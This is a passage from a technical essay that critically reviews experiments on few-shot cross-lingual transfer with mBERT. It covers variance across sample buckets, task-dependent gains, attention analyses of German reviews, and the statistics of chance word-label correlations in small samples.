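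The remaining two tasks require a label for every word. Part-of-speech tagging marks nouns, verbs and so on, here in 28 languages besides English. Named-entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations, in 39. Because a sentence contains several labels, K is the minimum number of times each label occurs in a bucket, not the number of sentences. Software adds random sentences until every label occurs at least K times, then removes any sentence it can without dropping a label below K. Even a small K produces a bucket with many labelled words, which is why Zhao and colleagues stopped at K = 4 for these tasks.

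Source-training took ten passes over the English data. Target-adapting took up to 50 passes over the bucket, ending early if accuracy on a separate development set in the target language stopped improving. Target-adapting updated all 179 million of mBERT's weights, which worked better than freezing most of the network.

### The luck of the draw

A score like this depends partly on which examples end up in the bucket and partly on the random choices the training software makes. Zhao and colleagues measured these effects separately with K = 1. When they kept one bucket and changed the random seed 40 times, accuracy varied by one or two points. With the seed fixed, the best and worst buckets were about 6 points apart for German reviews and about 10 for Spanish news.

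The gap between the best and worst of 40 draws is bound to be wide, about four standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviations were 1.6 points for German reviews and 2.4 for Spanish news, still large compared with the gains. Four labelled Spanish articles raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average, so, again assuming a bell curve, roughly one bucket in five would have left the model less accurate than it was without Spanish labels.

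Variation between buckets also affects comparisons between methods. If two equally good methods are each trained on their own single bucket of German reviews, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.6, or about 2.2 points. Zhao and colleagues published their buckets so that later researchers could compare methods on the same examples. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš, in *Don't Stop Fine-Tuning*, also report large variation in few-shot transfer and attribute it to models overfitting the small samples.

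The low figure for random seeds needs careful interpretation, though. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) reports that the order of the examples and the starting weights both matter when fine-tuning on two-class datasets. Neither could vary much in the German and Spanish runs. The model processed the whole bucket in one batch, so there was no order to change, and it started from the classifier trained in the English stage. The remaining variation came mostly from dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training.

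Chance can affect results much more in the English stage. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, fine-tuned mBERT on the English news data ten times with different seeds. Accuracy on English development data stayed within a point, but zero-shot accuracy ranged from 77.7% to 82.3% in Spanish and from 63.4% to 78.4% in French. Zhao and colleagues give a single zero-shot score per language and task, and their 40 buckets can't show how much that score would change with another English run. So the choice of bucket matters more than the seed in the second stage, but it isn't clear whether it matters more than the seed in the English stage.

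### Large gains in news and reviews, small ones in sentence pairs

The table shows mean accuracy over the 40 buckets for some of the languages:

| Task and language | Zero-shot | K = 1 | K = 8 | Change from zero-shot to K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, Russian | 72.33% | 77.40% | 81.91% | +9.58 |
| Reviews, German | 49.62% | 51.50% | 53.32% | +3.70 |
| XNLI, German | 70.32% | 70.58% | 70.70% | +0.38 |
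| XNLI, Thai | 46.17% | 49.43% | 52.16% | +5.99 |
| PAWS-X, Spanish | 88.25% | 87.90% | 87.85% | −0.40 |
| PAWS-X, Korean | 72.05% | 73.75% | 73.31% | +1.26 |

Averaged over all target languages, eight examples per class added 6.1 points in news, 4.4 in reviews, 1.2 in XNLI and 0.3 in PAWS-X. Much of the benefit came from the first few examples. In Russian news, for example, four articles produced more than half the gain that 32 did.

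The Spanish loss on PAWS-X is only 0.4 points. *Feature Aggregation in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Using Multilingual BERT* (2022) lists 2,000 pairs in the test set, so the loss is eight pairs. It is safer to say that the Spanish examples made no difference than that they did harm.

A lack of room for improvement can't explain why a few examples helped less on some tasks than on others. The German model was 8.6 points below the English one on news and 10.1 points below it on PAWS-X. Eight examples per class closed 43% of that gap on news and 4% on PAWS-X. They closed 25% of the gap on reviews and 3% on XNLI.

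Zhao and colleagues suggest that a few keywords are enough to identify most news topics, and a few opinion words are enough to improve predictions of a review's rating. A handful of labelled texts can supply some of these words. Such words don't help with PAWS-X, where the two sentences in a pair contain mostly the same words. The spread of the scores also fits this account. For German reviews, the standard deviation fell from 1.6 points at K = 1 to 0.6 at K = 8, as expected if larger buckets contained more of the useful words and fewer chance associations between words and labels. For Japanese PAWS-X, it rose from 0.8 to 1.3 while the mean barely changed, which indicates that more examples changed the model more, but in no consistent direction.

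But the tasks also differ in how their data was made. The translated pairs in XNLI and PAWS-X have the same content in every language, whereas the news stories and reviews are original texts. *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) takes its reviews from six national marketplaces, and the Chinese ones are mostly about books. A model trained on English has to handle a new language and a new mix of products at once, and a bucket of Chinese reviews contains information about both. Chinese gained the most of the five review languages, at 6.0 points. Some of the advantage of news and reviews may therefore come from unfamiliar content rather than from the kind of reasoning the task requires.

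Keung and colleagues' corpus has 200,000 training reviews per language, and mBERT trained on all the German ones reached 62.0%. The 40 reviews, eight per star rating, closed about 30% of the gap between the starting score of 49.6% and that result.

### The Thai exception

Thai gained six points, while most other XNLI languages gained less than one and a half. Zhao and colleagues' model started from an unusually low 46.17% in Thai. Across Keung and colleagues' ten runs, zero-shot accuracy in Thai ranged from 51.0% to 55.3%. After adaptation with eight examples per class, Zhao and colleagues' model averaged 52.16%, near the bottom of that range.

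The Thai examples seem to have repaired a weak starting model rather than improved it beyond what English training can achieve. That is useful in practice, because a developer can't tell from English accuracy whether a model is weak in Thai, but it is poor evidence that 24 examples can teach a model to reason about Thai sentence pairs. Swahili is a milder case, with a gain of 2.9 points, from 48.1% to 51.0%, that is about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the ten English runs. Without Thai, the average gain on XNLI falls from 1.2 points to 0.8.

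### Training without English

A small gain from the target-language examples can mean that they contain little the model can use, or that English training has already supplied most of it. To find out how much the model can learn from a bucket alone, Zhao and colleagues skipped source-training and fine-tuned the pretrained mBERT directly on the target-language bucket. They report the result as a drop from the usual two-stage score, and subtracting the drop gives the accuracy of the bucket alone:

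- German news, K = 8: 91.98 − 7.67 = 84.31%
- German PAWS-X, K = 8: 84.23 − 30.82 = 53.41%

Trained on 32 German news articles and no English labels, mBERT comes within four points of the model trained only on English, which scored 88.30% in German. With four topics, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Adding the English data to the 32 articles helps, but either source alone provides most of what the model needs for this task.

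Training on 16 German paraphrase pairs did not raise accuracy above the roughly 56% that always answering "not a paraphrase" would score. German accuracy averaged 53.0% with two pairs and 53.4% with 16, and the other five languages also stayed between 52% and 55%. Nearly all of the adapted model's ability to tell German paraphrases from scrambled sentences must therefore come from pretraining combined with the English PAWS pairs.

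mBERT may still be able to learn the task from German data. Yang and colleagues raised its scores with machine-translated training pairs, but they had tens of thousands of them. Sixteen pairs are probably too few to learn how word order affects meaning, especially for a classifier that starts from random weights. The news classifier also started from random weights and did well with 32 articles, but its results were erratic with only four (K = 1), where the standard deviation for German news was 9.0 points without English and 1.5 with it.

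With K = 4, adding English examples helped Vietnamese entity recognition far more than Vietnamese part-of-speech tagging. Entity recognition rose from 29.6 to 71.1 F1, while part-of-speech tagging rose only from 72.0 to 72.4. (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds, on a scale up to 100.) A likely reason is that every word in a part-of-speech bucket carries an informative label, and common words such as prepositions recur in the test sentences. Most words in an entity bucket are not names, and the names that do occur seldom recur. The model therefore has to learn what a name looks like in context, and the English examples help greatly with that.

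### Shared vocabulary and gains in tagging

Few-shot transfer brought its largest improvements in tagging. A K = 1 bucket raised Urdu part-of-speech tagging from 52.4 to 75.0 and Japanese from 47.6 to 75.8. Dutch, which started at 88.4, gained 0.6. In general, languages in non-Latin scripts gained about twice as much as those in the Latin alphabet, with gains of 11.4 points against 5.4 in part-of-speech tagging and 6.2 against 3.0 in entity recognition.

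Zhao and colleagues looked for a finer pattern by measuring how much of the English vocabulary also occurs in a language's buckets:

shared vocabulary(L) = |V_L ∩ V_English| / |V_English|

where V_L is the set of words in all 40 buckets of language L. They compared this with the gain in F1 using two correlations. Spearman's coefficient compares only the rankings, while Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For part-of-speech tagging these were −0.63 and −0.50, and for entity recognition −0.34 and −0.35. The less vocabulary a language shares with English, the more it tends to gain. A count of six word-order features that a language has in common with English gave similar results for part-of-speech tagging (−0.57 and −0.54) and weaker ones for entity recognition (−0.37 and −0.10).

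They explain the correlation by arguing that English training is of limited use for a language unlike English, so the bucket has more to add. Consistent with this, the adapted models often corrected words that appear in the bucket. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because the gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, and a lower zero-shot score leaves more to gain. Dutch had too high a zero-shot score to improve by 22 points, however good its examples were.

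The correlations are moderate, and individual languages can depart widely from them. In the part-of-speech buckets, Hebrew shares less vocabulary with English than Japanese does, yet Hebrew gained 3.6 points and Japanese gained 28.2. In entity recognition, Indonesian gained 17.8 points despite using the Latin alphabet, while Korean, which doesn't use it, gained 0.8.

Two of the largest gains in entity recognition also depend on very low starting scores. With K = 4, Chinese rose from 14.0 to 48.5 and Japanese from 7.2 to 32.9. But *XTREME* (2020), a collection of multilingual tests that uses the same kind of entity data, lists zero-shot mBERT scores of 42.7 for Chinese and 29.0 for Japanese. Measured from those scores, the gains would be about six and four points. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of XTREME, which is roughly true for most languages but not for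 these two.

More recent experiments support the idea that models transfer less from English when the languages share fewer tokens. Kallini and colleagues controlled the shared vocabulary of small bilingual models and also varied which tokens the languages shared. Sharing only the tokens with the most similar meanings in English and Arabic gave 61.1% accuracy on Arabic XNLI, almost the same as sharing all of them (61.3%). Sharing only those with the least similar meanings gave 49.4%, and sharing none gave 32.9%, which is chance level. The tokens with similar meanings made up just 10% to 20% of the text. A raw count of shared words, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, gives a borrowed name the same weight as an accidental match.

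Grammar may also need shared tokens to transfer between languages. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small generative models on one language and then on English text from which they had removed sentences that show how verbs agree with distant subjects, such as "The dogs near the donkey play". In some runs, the text in the first language included such sentences. The clearest result came from a control that used English in both stages. Including these sentences in the first stage raised later accuracy by 5.5 points when the two stages shared all their tokens, by 5.8 when they shared only 1,000, and by 0.8 when they shared none. From German to English, the corresponding gains were 1.7, 2.7 and 0.8 points. All the models stayed fairly close to chance, and the main network was frozen during the second stage, so the result may not apply to ordinary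 fine-tuning of mBERT.

Across many natural languages, shared vocabulary is a weaker predictor. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested part-of-speech taggers built partly on mBERT, with 70 training languages and 153 test languages. For each test language, they measured the correlation between zero-shot accuracy and the word overlap of the training and test data, which averaged 0.33. The correlation with grammatical similarity was slightly higher for tagging, at 0.37, and much higher for parsing (0.57, against 0.34 for word overlap). Related languages tend to be similar in both vocabulary and grammar, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from shared words.

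Counting identical tokens is especially unhelpful when two languages use different scripts, as Hindi and Urdu do. In *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) propose measuring instead how consistently a statistical program can match the tokens of one language with their translations in the other. In one set of part-of-speech experiments, the similarity of the two languages' token counts correlated with zero-shot accuracy with a strength of 0.65 when the scripts were the same and 0.08 when they differed. For the new measure, the strengths were 0.52 and 0.46. The new measure was not better on every task, and on XNLI the older one was often as good or better. But it may help explain why Hebrew and Japanese behaved so differently in Zhao and colleagues' data. Both share almost no written words with English, but that is a poor guide to how well mBERT connects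 their words with English ones.

These newer studies make it more credible that low shared vocabulary leads to poor zero-shot transfer, but none of them added a few labelled examples afterwards. It is still unclear whether a bucket makes up for the missing vocabulary itself or for the differences in grammar that go with it.

### A few examples and thousands more for model selection

Zhao and colleagues used only mBERT, with English as the only source language. XLM-R was trained on far more text in many of the languages where mBERT is weak, so a bucket might improve it less, but their experiments can't show whether it does.

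A more awkward limit is the experiment's reliance on a large development set. Accuracy on labelled data in the target language determined when target-adapting ended and which version of the model was kept. For German reviews, this set has 5,000 examples, while the bucket has between five and 40. A developer who really had 5,000 labelled German reviews would train on most of them. *Por Qué Não Utiliser Alla Språk?* (2022) calls such development sets "unrealistically large" and includes few-shot training without them.

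These experiments use labels outside the bucket to decide when to stop training. In about 32% of the K = 1 buckets for entity recognition, the model was at its best after a single pass, and further training made it worse. The same happened in ten of the 40 German review buckets. Someone with only the bucket would not know when to stop. Early stopping may also partly explain the near-zero changes on PAWS-X, because a model that stops training as soon as its accuracy declines has little chance to get much worse.

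The zero-shot models did not have the same help, because Zhao and colleagues chose them using English development data. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from better selection. When Keung and colleagues selected versions of their English-trained models using Thai instead of English development data, the best Thai result on XNLI rose from 55.3% to 57.3%, without any training on Thai labels. The best French result stayed at 74.6%. A two-point gain like the one in Thai could not account for the nearly ten points gained in Russian news, but it is larger than most of the gains on XNLI.

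## What the model learned from the few examples

Accuracy scores measure how much a bucket helps, but not what the model learned from it. Zhao and colleagues examined this in two tasks where few-shot transfer works well, part-of-speech tagging and rating reviews. They conclude that few-shot models "mostly rely on shallow lexical features present in the few shots", and that such cues generalise poorly. Their tagging data reasonably support the first claim, but the evidence from reviews is much weaker. None of their experiments tests whether the cues generalise.

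### Persian words in the bucket and in the test set

With one K = 1 bucket, mBERT's score on Persian part-of-speech tagging rose from 65.7 to 80.8. To see which words were behind the gain, Zhao and colleagues took ten buckets and compared two kinds of word set. The set B_i contains the words that occur in bucket *i*. The set C_k contains the test words that the zero-shot model tagged wrongly and the model adapted on bucket *k* tagged correctly. The Jaccard index measures how similar two such sets are:

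J(B_i, C_k) = |B_i ∩ C_k| / |B_i ∪ C_k|

The index is 0 if the sets have no word in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose a bucket contains 100 different words, the adapted model corrects 300, and 50 words are in both sets. The union then has 350 words, and the index is 50/350, or 0.14.

Zhao and colleagues compared each of ten buckets with each of ten sets of corrections and charted the 100 values, using brighter cells for higher values. The diagonal, which pairs each bucket with the corrections of the model trained on it, is bright. So each model mainly corrected words that resemble those in its own bucket more than those in the other nine. If the examples had mainly taught general facts about Persian, such as that adjectives follow nouns, the corrections would have been much the same whichever bucket the model was trained on. The chart doesn't show how large the overlap is, because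 the values were rescaled to bring out the differences between buckets. In a separate count over 40 buckets each for Persian, Urdu and Hindi, Zhao and colleagues found that many of the corrected words occurred in the bucket the model was trained on.

This is good evidence that the models learned about particular words. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the definition. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts a strict view, from Gardner and colleagues, with the usual view in research on causation. On the strict view, every simple correlation between an input feature and a label in a language understanding task is spurious, so any link between a word and a tag is suspect. The causal view treats a correlation as spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. Most links between words and tags are harmless by that definition, since a word's identity is a large part of what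 makes it a preposition or a noun, and a person learning Persian also has to memorise that "dar" means "in".

But "dar" can also mean "door". A tagger that always labels it a preposition would be right most of the time and wrong when it means "door", which would be a shortcut in the ordinary sense. Zhao and colleagues' analysis can't detect this because C_k contains only corrections. A list of the words that the zero-shot model tagged correctly and the adapted model got wrong would be better evidence, especially if many of those words had two possible tags.

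The test sentences also come from the same collections as the buckets, so the two are likely to share vocabulary, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The gains might be smaller on Persian text from another source. That would make the bucket less useful, but it wouldn't mean that the model had learned anything false about Persian.

### One review for each star rating

For reviews, Zhao and colleagues compared confusion matrices, which count how often a model gives each rating to reviews with each true rating. The test set has 1,000 reviews per rating in each language. The table below shows how many the model rated correctly before and after adaptation with one example per rating. The figures after adaptation are averages over five buckets.

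| True rating | German, zero-shot | German, K = 1 | Chinese, zero-shot | Chinese, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 292 | 526 | 599 | 570 |
| 2 stars | 630 | 554 | 543 | 416 |
| 3 stars | 497 | 369 | 266 | 219 |
| 4 stars | 525 | 471 | 322 | 395 |
| 5 stars | 537 | 670 | 290 | 555 |

The gains were mostly in one-star and five-star reviews. The zero-shot model gave two stars to 584 of the 1,000 German one-star reviews, and adaptation reduced this to 361. In Chinese, the number of five-star reviews that received four stars fell from 462 to 314. Predictions for the middle ratings mostly got worse, although those for Chinese four-star reviews improved.

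The same shift also created errors. The number of German two-star reviews that the model rated one star rose from 45 to 176. Comparing the two German matrices row by row shows that, on average, the model's rating changed for at least 811 of the 5,000 reviews, but the number of correct ratings rose by only 109.

Accuracy counts all wrong ratings equally, so the adapted models look better on it than on a measure of how far off each rating is. In German, the average distance between the predicted and true ratings was 0.61 stars before adaptation and 0.63 after. In Chinese, it was 0.84 both times. The adapted models were exactly right more often, but their mistakes were larger. For example, the number of Chinese one-star reviews predicted as five-star rose from 16 to 67.

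The matrices are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' idea that a few opinion words produce the gains, since strong words such as "terrible" or "perfect" would mostly help with extreme ratings. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned to use the ends of the scale more often. The zero-shot model gave one star to only 371 of the 5,000 German reviews, although 1,000 had that label, and five stars to only 422 of the Chinese ones. After adaptation, these counts rose to 805 and 960. A bucket with one review per rating could teach a model to correct this imbalance without teaching it much about any word.

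Another of their experiments makes this explanation more plausible. They froze the encoder and trained only the classifier on top, which has 3,845 weights for five ratings. Each review's summary vector therefore stayed exactly as the English-trained model computed it. With one example per rating, training only the classifier raised German accuracy by 1.2 points, nearly two thirds of the 1.9 points gained by training the whole network. In Chinese, the gains were 1.5 points for the classifier alone and 2.8 for the whole network.

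Much of the gain therefore doesn't require the encoder to become more sensitive to any word. It could still involve words, because the summary vector may already contain a trace of "nicht" that the classifier learns to weight more heavily. Zhao and colleagues don't report confusion matrices for the frozen models, which might have shown whether those models made the same shift towards the extremes.

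When the English-trained classifier was replaced with random weights and trained together with the small layer below it, five German reviews brought accuracy to only 38.5%. Forty reviews brought it to 49.5%, almost exactly the zero-shot model's accuracy. A few reviews can adjust a rating scale that the model learned in English, but the model needs dozens to relearn one from German examples.

### "Nicht" and the watch that looked nice

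The claim about "nicht" ("not") is based on German reviews that the zero-shot model correctly gave two stars and an adapted model wrongly gave one. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, the customer complains that a watch didn't run for even a minute ("ging nicht einmal eine Minute"), then adds that it looks very nice. The true rating is two stars because the review isn't entirely negative.

To find out what had changed, they looked at attention. mBERT processes text in 12 layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token by mixing information from all the tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the mix. For each receiving token, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each layer has 12 heads, each with its own set of weights. In the top layer, the weights for the special token at the start of the text determine what goes into the summary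 vector that the classifier receives.

Zhao and colleagues averaged these weights over the 12 heads and compared the model before and after adaptation on one German bucket. These tokens changed most:

| Token | Change in attention |
|---|---|
| Separator between parts of the input | +4.13 |
| Full stop | +2.91 |
| "nicht" ("not") | +1.84 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.75 |
| "Die" ("the") | −0.92 |
| "sehr" ("very") | −0.81 |

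They give no unit for the figures, which are presumably percentage points, since the weights can't exceed 1. They argue that "nicht" alone is not a reliable sign of a bad review, and that giving reviews the lowest rating just because they contain it is a poor strategy. That is true, but the table doesn't show that the model follows this strategy. The separator and the full stop gained more attention than "nicht", yet that is no reason to conclude that the model treats a full stop as evidence for one star.

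The choice of reviews is also a problem, because Zhao and colleagues examined only those that the model wrongly moved from two stars to one. After the same adaptation, the model correctly rated 234 more one-star reviews and wrongly gave one star to 131 more two-star reviews. If attention to "nicht" rose just as much in the reviews that the model now gets right, the increase wouldn't explain the errors. They would also need to look at reviews that contain "nicht" and that the model still gives two stars.

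The watch review is a weak example of a misleading cue. The customer uses "nicht" to say that the watch doesn't run, which is a serious defect. Many people would expect such a review to have one star, so the model's answer is a near miss. The model also received the review's title and product category, which Zhao and colleagues don't print, and the title could have influenced the rating.

They also don't report whether the bucket contained "nicht", or in which review. Without that information, it isn't clear that the model learned the cue from the German examples. It may have learned in English that "not" goes with low ratings and applied this to German from the start. Adaptation may then have made it slightly more likely to give one star.

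### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain what a model does. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on English tasks with BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and this measure was about 0.3, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

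Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". They found another set that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a chart of the original weights would mislead a reader.

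Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation result but dispute the second test. A trained network learns the components that compute its attention weights together with all its other components. Jain and Wallace instead replaced the weights for one text at a time, without producing a network that would compute the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also think it matters little that other weights fit, because attention offers one of several possible explanations.

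They also showed that attention weights contain useful information by taking them from a trained BiLSTM and using them in a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDb film reviews, this model reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 when every word counted equally. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network they had trained to give similar predictions to the BiLSTM but different attention weights.

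This debate is still open, and according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), it is unlikely to be resolved soon. The networks in both papers had only one attention layer, though, and it is harder to justify using attention to explain mBERT's predictions. By the top layer, the vector at the position of "nicht" contains information from the whole review. More attention to that position could therefore mean that the model gives more weight to what the review negates, which would be a good thing to learn.

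A closer test comes from Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*. (This is a different Zhao.) They studied the measure used for "nicht", the attention of the special token in the last layer, in fully fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R. They deleted the tokens R with the most attention from a text *x* and measured how far the probability of the predicted label ŷ fell:

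drop = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R))

They adjusted this for the model's output on an empty input, then divided it by the result for randomly chosen tokens. A score of 1 means that attention is no better than chance at finding the words that matter. mBERT scored 1.90 on Spanish reviews and 2.15 on French ones, so attention does carry information in the same encoder and kind of task that Zhao and colleagues studied. XLM-R scored slightly below 1 on the same reviews, and mBERT scored about 1 on XNLI and PAWS-X in both languages.

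This gives the "nicht" result a little support. Zhao and Aletras trained on 2,000 reviews per language, not five, and they deleted between 10% and 50% of the tokens at once. Their scores show that the most attended words in a review tend to matter together, but not that a small increase in attention to one word changes the rating.

### Sentence pairs

Zhao and colleagues extend their conclusion to few-shot fine-tuning in general, including inference and paraphrase, but they report no analysis of words or attention for those two tasks. Their evidence there is that the examples barely improve accuracy. Accuracy would stay flat if the model learned nothing from 16 paraphrase pairs, but also if it learned a bad cue that corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. In the German reviews, a small net change hid many changed predictions, so confusion matrices for XNLI and PAWS-X would have been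 useful.

The paper's own PAWS-X scores are evidence against the claim that the adapted model relies mostly on words from the bucket. Training on 16 German pairs is nearly useless without English training, so accuracy would have fallen far below 84% if word cues from the bucket had replaced what the model learned in English. The model also had most of its accuracy on German reviews before adaptation, which is weaker evidence against the claim. Words in the bucket may explain much of what changes in few-shot transfer, but not most of what the model can do.

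The paper does not directly test the claim that the cues generalise poorly. Every test set resembles the data the buckets came from, so a model that relies on shortcuts could still do well. Zhao and colleagues cite studies of shortcuts in English, including Niven and Kao's, and it is reasonable to suspect that training on a few German reviews would have similar effects. To confirm this, they would need German reviews in which the suspected cues point to the wrong label.

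### Changing the word

A more direct approach is to change the word and see whether the rating changes. Zhao and colleagues did not try this with "nicht". Simply deleting it from the watch review would not have shown much, because the complaint would become "Die Uhr ging einmal eine Minute", roughly "The watch once ran for a minute". That still describes a broken watch, so it is hard to say what rating a good model should give.

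In other sentences, deleting a word shows only that it affects the prediction, and a negation should affect the prediction, as Joshi and colleagues point out. A test for a shortcut therefore has to include reviews in which "nicht" makes the statement positive.

If a model interprets "Ich habe den Kauf nicht bereut" ("I have not regretted the purchase") correctly, deleting "nicht" should lower its rating, because the customer now regrets the purchase. If the model just treats "nicht" as a sign of a bad review, the deletion should raise the rating. Comparing the model's ratings of both versions before and after adaptation would show whether the German examples had created or strengthened the cue. The word "bereut" ("regretted") could also mislead a model, so the test would need many sentences with different verbs.

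The 40 published buckets allow another comparison. Some K = 1 buckets presumably have "nicht" only in the one-star review, and others have it in a four- or five-star review. If the model learns the cue from its few examples, models trained on the first group should rate sentences with "nicht" lower than models trained on the second. If the ratings don't differ, the model probably either learned the cue in English training or doesn't use it.

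A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that makes such changes to test word cues in few-shot multilingual encoders, but several cover parts of the problem. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a severe shortcut in XLM-R, though the training set was large and the cue was not a word. In a collection of about 10,000 Urdu news articles, the fake ones averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A model trained on this collection labelled 99.7% of the articles in a second collection as fake, although half were real. Real and fake articles there both averaged at least 160 words, so a rule that long articles are fake would produce almost exactly this result. The two collections also differ in topic, which could account for some of the errors.

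Large generative models could make the edited reviews cheaply. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested three of them on minimal edits meant to change a text's label, in six languages including German. The models tended to edit similar words in English, German and Spanish. Edits generally succeeded more often in English than in the other languages, and a common fault was copying the text instead of editing it properly. A German speaker would still have to check the results.

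How a word is removed can also affect the result. *ICE* (2026) tests whether the words that an explanation method highlights influence a model's output, by deleting them or replacing them with other text. Its scores ranged from 12.0% to 82.7% across languages and models, and for some models they depended heavily on whether it deleted or replaced the words. A test of "nicht" should therefore do both, because a missing word may affect a model's output for reasons unrelated to negation.

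The most relevant recent experiment changes the network's internal vectors and leaves the text alone. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six generative models as they translated sentences. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For 150 pairs in one language, they computed the average difference between the internal vectors *h* at a chosen layer:

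d = (1/150) · Σ (h_negative − h_positive)

Adding a multiple of *d* to a new sentence's vectors should make the model translate the sentence as negative, and subtracting it should remove a negation. The direction computed from English pairs had these effects in French, Vietnamese and Chinese too. Adding it introduced a negation in 48% to 100% of cases, and subtracting it removed one in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and language. Random directions almost never had these effects.

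These models therefore share much of their representation of "not" between languages. If the same is true of mBERT, a learned link between "not" and low ratings could pass from English to German without any German examples, and Zhao and colleagues' bucket may have contributed little to it. Nguyen and colleagues tested neither encoders nor German, and translation is a different task from rating reviews. But their method would suit this problem well. It could be used to subtract the negation direction from the adapted model's vectors for favourable reviews that contain "nicht", to test whether the ratings go up.

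## Why a small sample makes words look predictive

The German bucket behind the watch review may have contained "nicht" only in one-star reviews. That could easily happen by chance, because many words in a handful of texts appear under only one label. A model trained on those texts alone cannot distinguish these coincidences from the words that matter. Many rules fit the texts, and what the model learns depends on which one it favours.

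### Chance patterns in 16 texts

The numbers here are an illustration, not data from an experiment. A bucket for a two-class task holds 16 reviews, eight favourable and eight unfavourable, and a word that has nothing to do with the label occurs in *m* of them. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose *m* things out of *n*. There are C(16, m) equally likely ways to place the word, and C(8, m) of them lie wholly inside any one class. The probability that the word occurs in only one class is therefore

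P = 2 · C(8, m) / C(16, m).

If a word is unrelated to the label and occurs in three reviews, the probability that all three belong to the same class is 2 · 56/560, or 0.20. The probability is 0.077 for four reviews and 0.026 for five. Among 100 such words that each occur in three reviews, about 20 will therefore occur in only one class by chance. This count varies more from bucket to bucket if the words tend to occur together, but its average is still 20.

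A word that really signals dissatisfaction can look less predictive than the 20 words that match the labels by chance. If "disappointed" occurs in four unfavourable reviews and one favourable one ("I was not disappointed"), a rule that labels every review containing it unfavourable makes one mistake on the sample, while rules based on the 20 chance words make none.

Collecting more reviews makes any particular word occur more often, so it is less likely to appear in only one class by chance. A word found in 5% of reviews occurs in about eight out of 160, and the probability that all eight fall in one class is 0.0065. More reviews don't lower this probability for words that still occur only three times. Even in a very large balanced sample, it is 2 · (1/2)³, or 0.25.

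With five reviews, one for each star rating, chance associations are even more likely. Suppose that "nicht" occurs in 40% of German reviews whatever their rating. The probability that it occurs in exactly one of the five is 5 · 0.4 · 0.6⁴, or 0.26. It occurs only in the one-star review about 5% of the time, or in about two buckets out of 40. In those two, "nicht" is a perfect cue for one star, but so is every other word that only the one-star review contains, so a rule based on any of them fits the five reviews equally well.

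### A significance test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that takes account of both how strongly a word leans towards a label and how often it occurs:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that come with the label, and p₀ is the share expected for an uninformative word. p₀ is 1/2 with two balanced labels and 1/3 with three. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation.

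In the invented bucket, a word in three reviews, all favourable, has p̂ = 1 and z = 0.5 / √(0.25/3) = 1.73. Under the bell-curve approximation, an unrelated word would score at least this high about 4% of the time, which many researchers would call significant. The exact probability is 10%. This is half of the 0.20 above because the test covers one class at a time. Gardner and colleagues point out that the bell-curve approximation holds only for large *n*.

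Testing many words at once also requires a stricter threshold. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and divided the permitted error rate of 1% by that number, which requires a z of about 5. In the bucket of 16 reviews, the strongest possible cue is a word that appears in all eight reviews of one class and none of the other, and its z is 2.83. An exact calculation with a looser error rate of 5% helps a little, but if the bucket contains 300 different words, only that perfect cue would stand out from chance. A developer therefore can't use a significance test to find out which words in a bucket to trust.

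With half a million pairs, the same test is very sensitive. A word that occurs 10,000 times and appears in pairs labelled "neutral" 36% of the time instead of 33.3% has a z of 5.7. Many words in SNLI have slight associations like this. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Ranking by pointwise mutual information, as Gururangan and colleagues did, tends to miss such words because it doesn't account for how much evidence supports each association.

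Slight leans toward a label also affect models. Gardner and colleagues took an encoder trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. Its predicted probability of contradiction was 12.5 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for contradiction than for the 50 with the lowest. The differences were 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. An encoder trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, showed a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment. It was a different encoder, so dataset size may not fully explain the smaller difference. A model may also treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

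### Ordinary language produces correlations too

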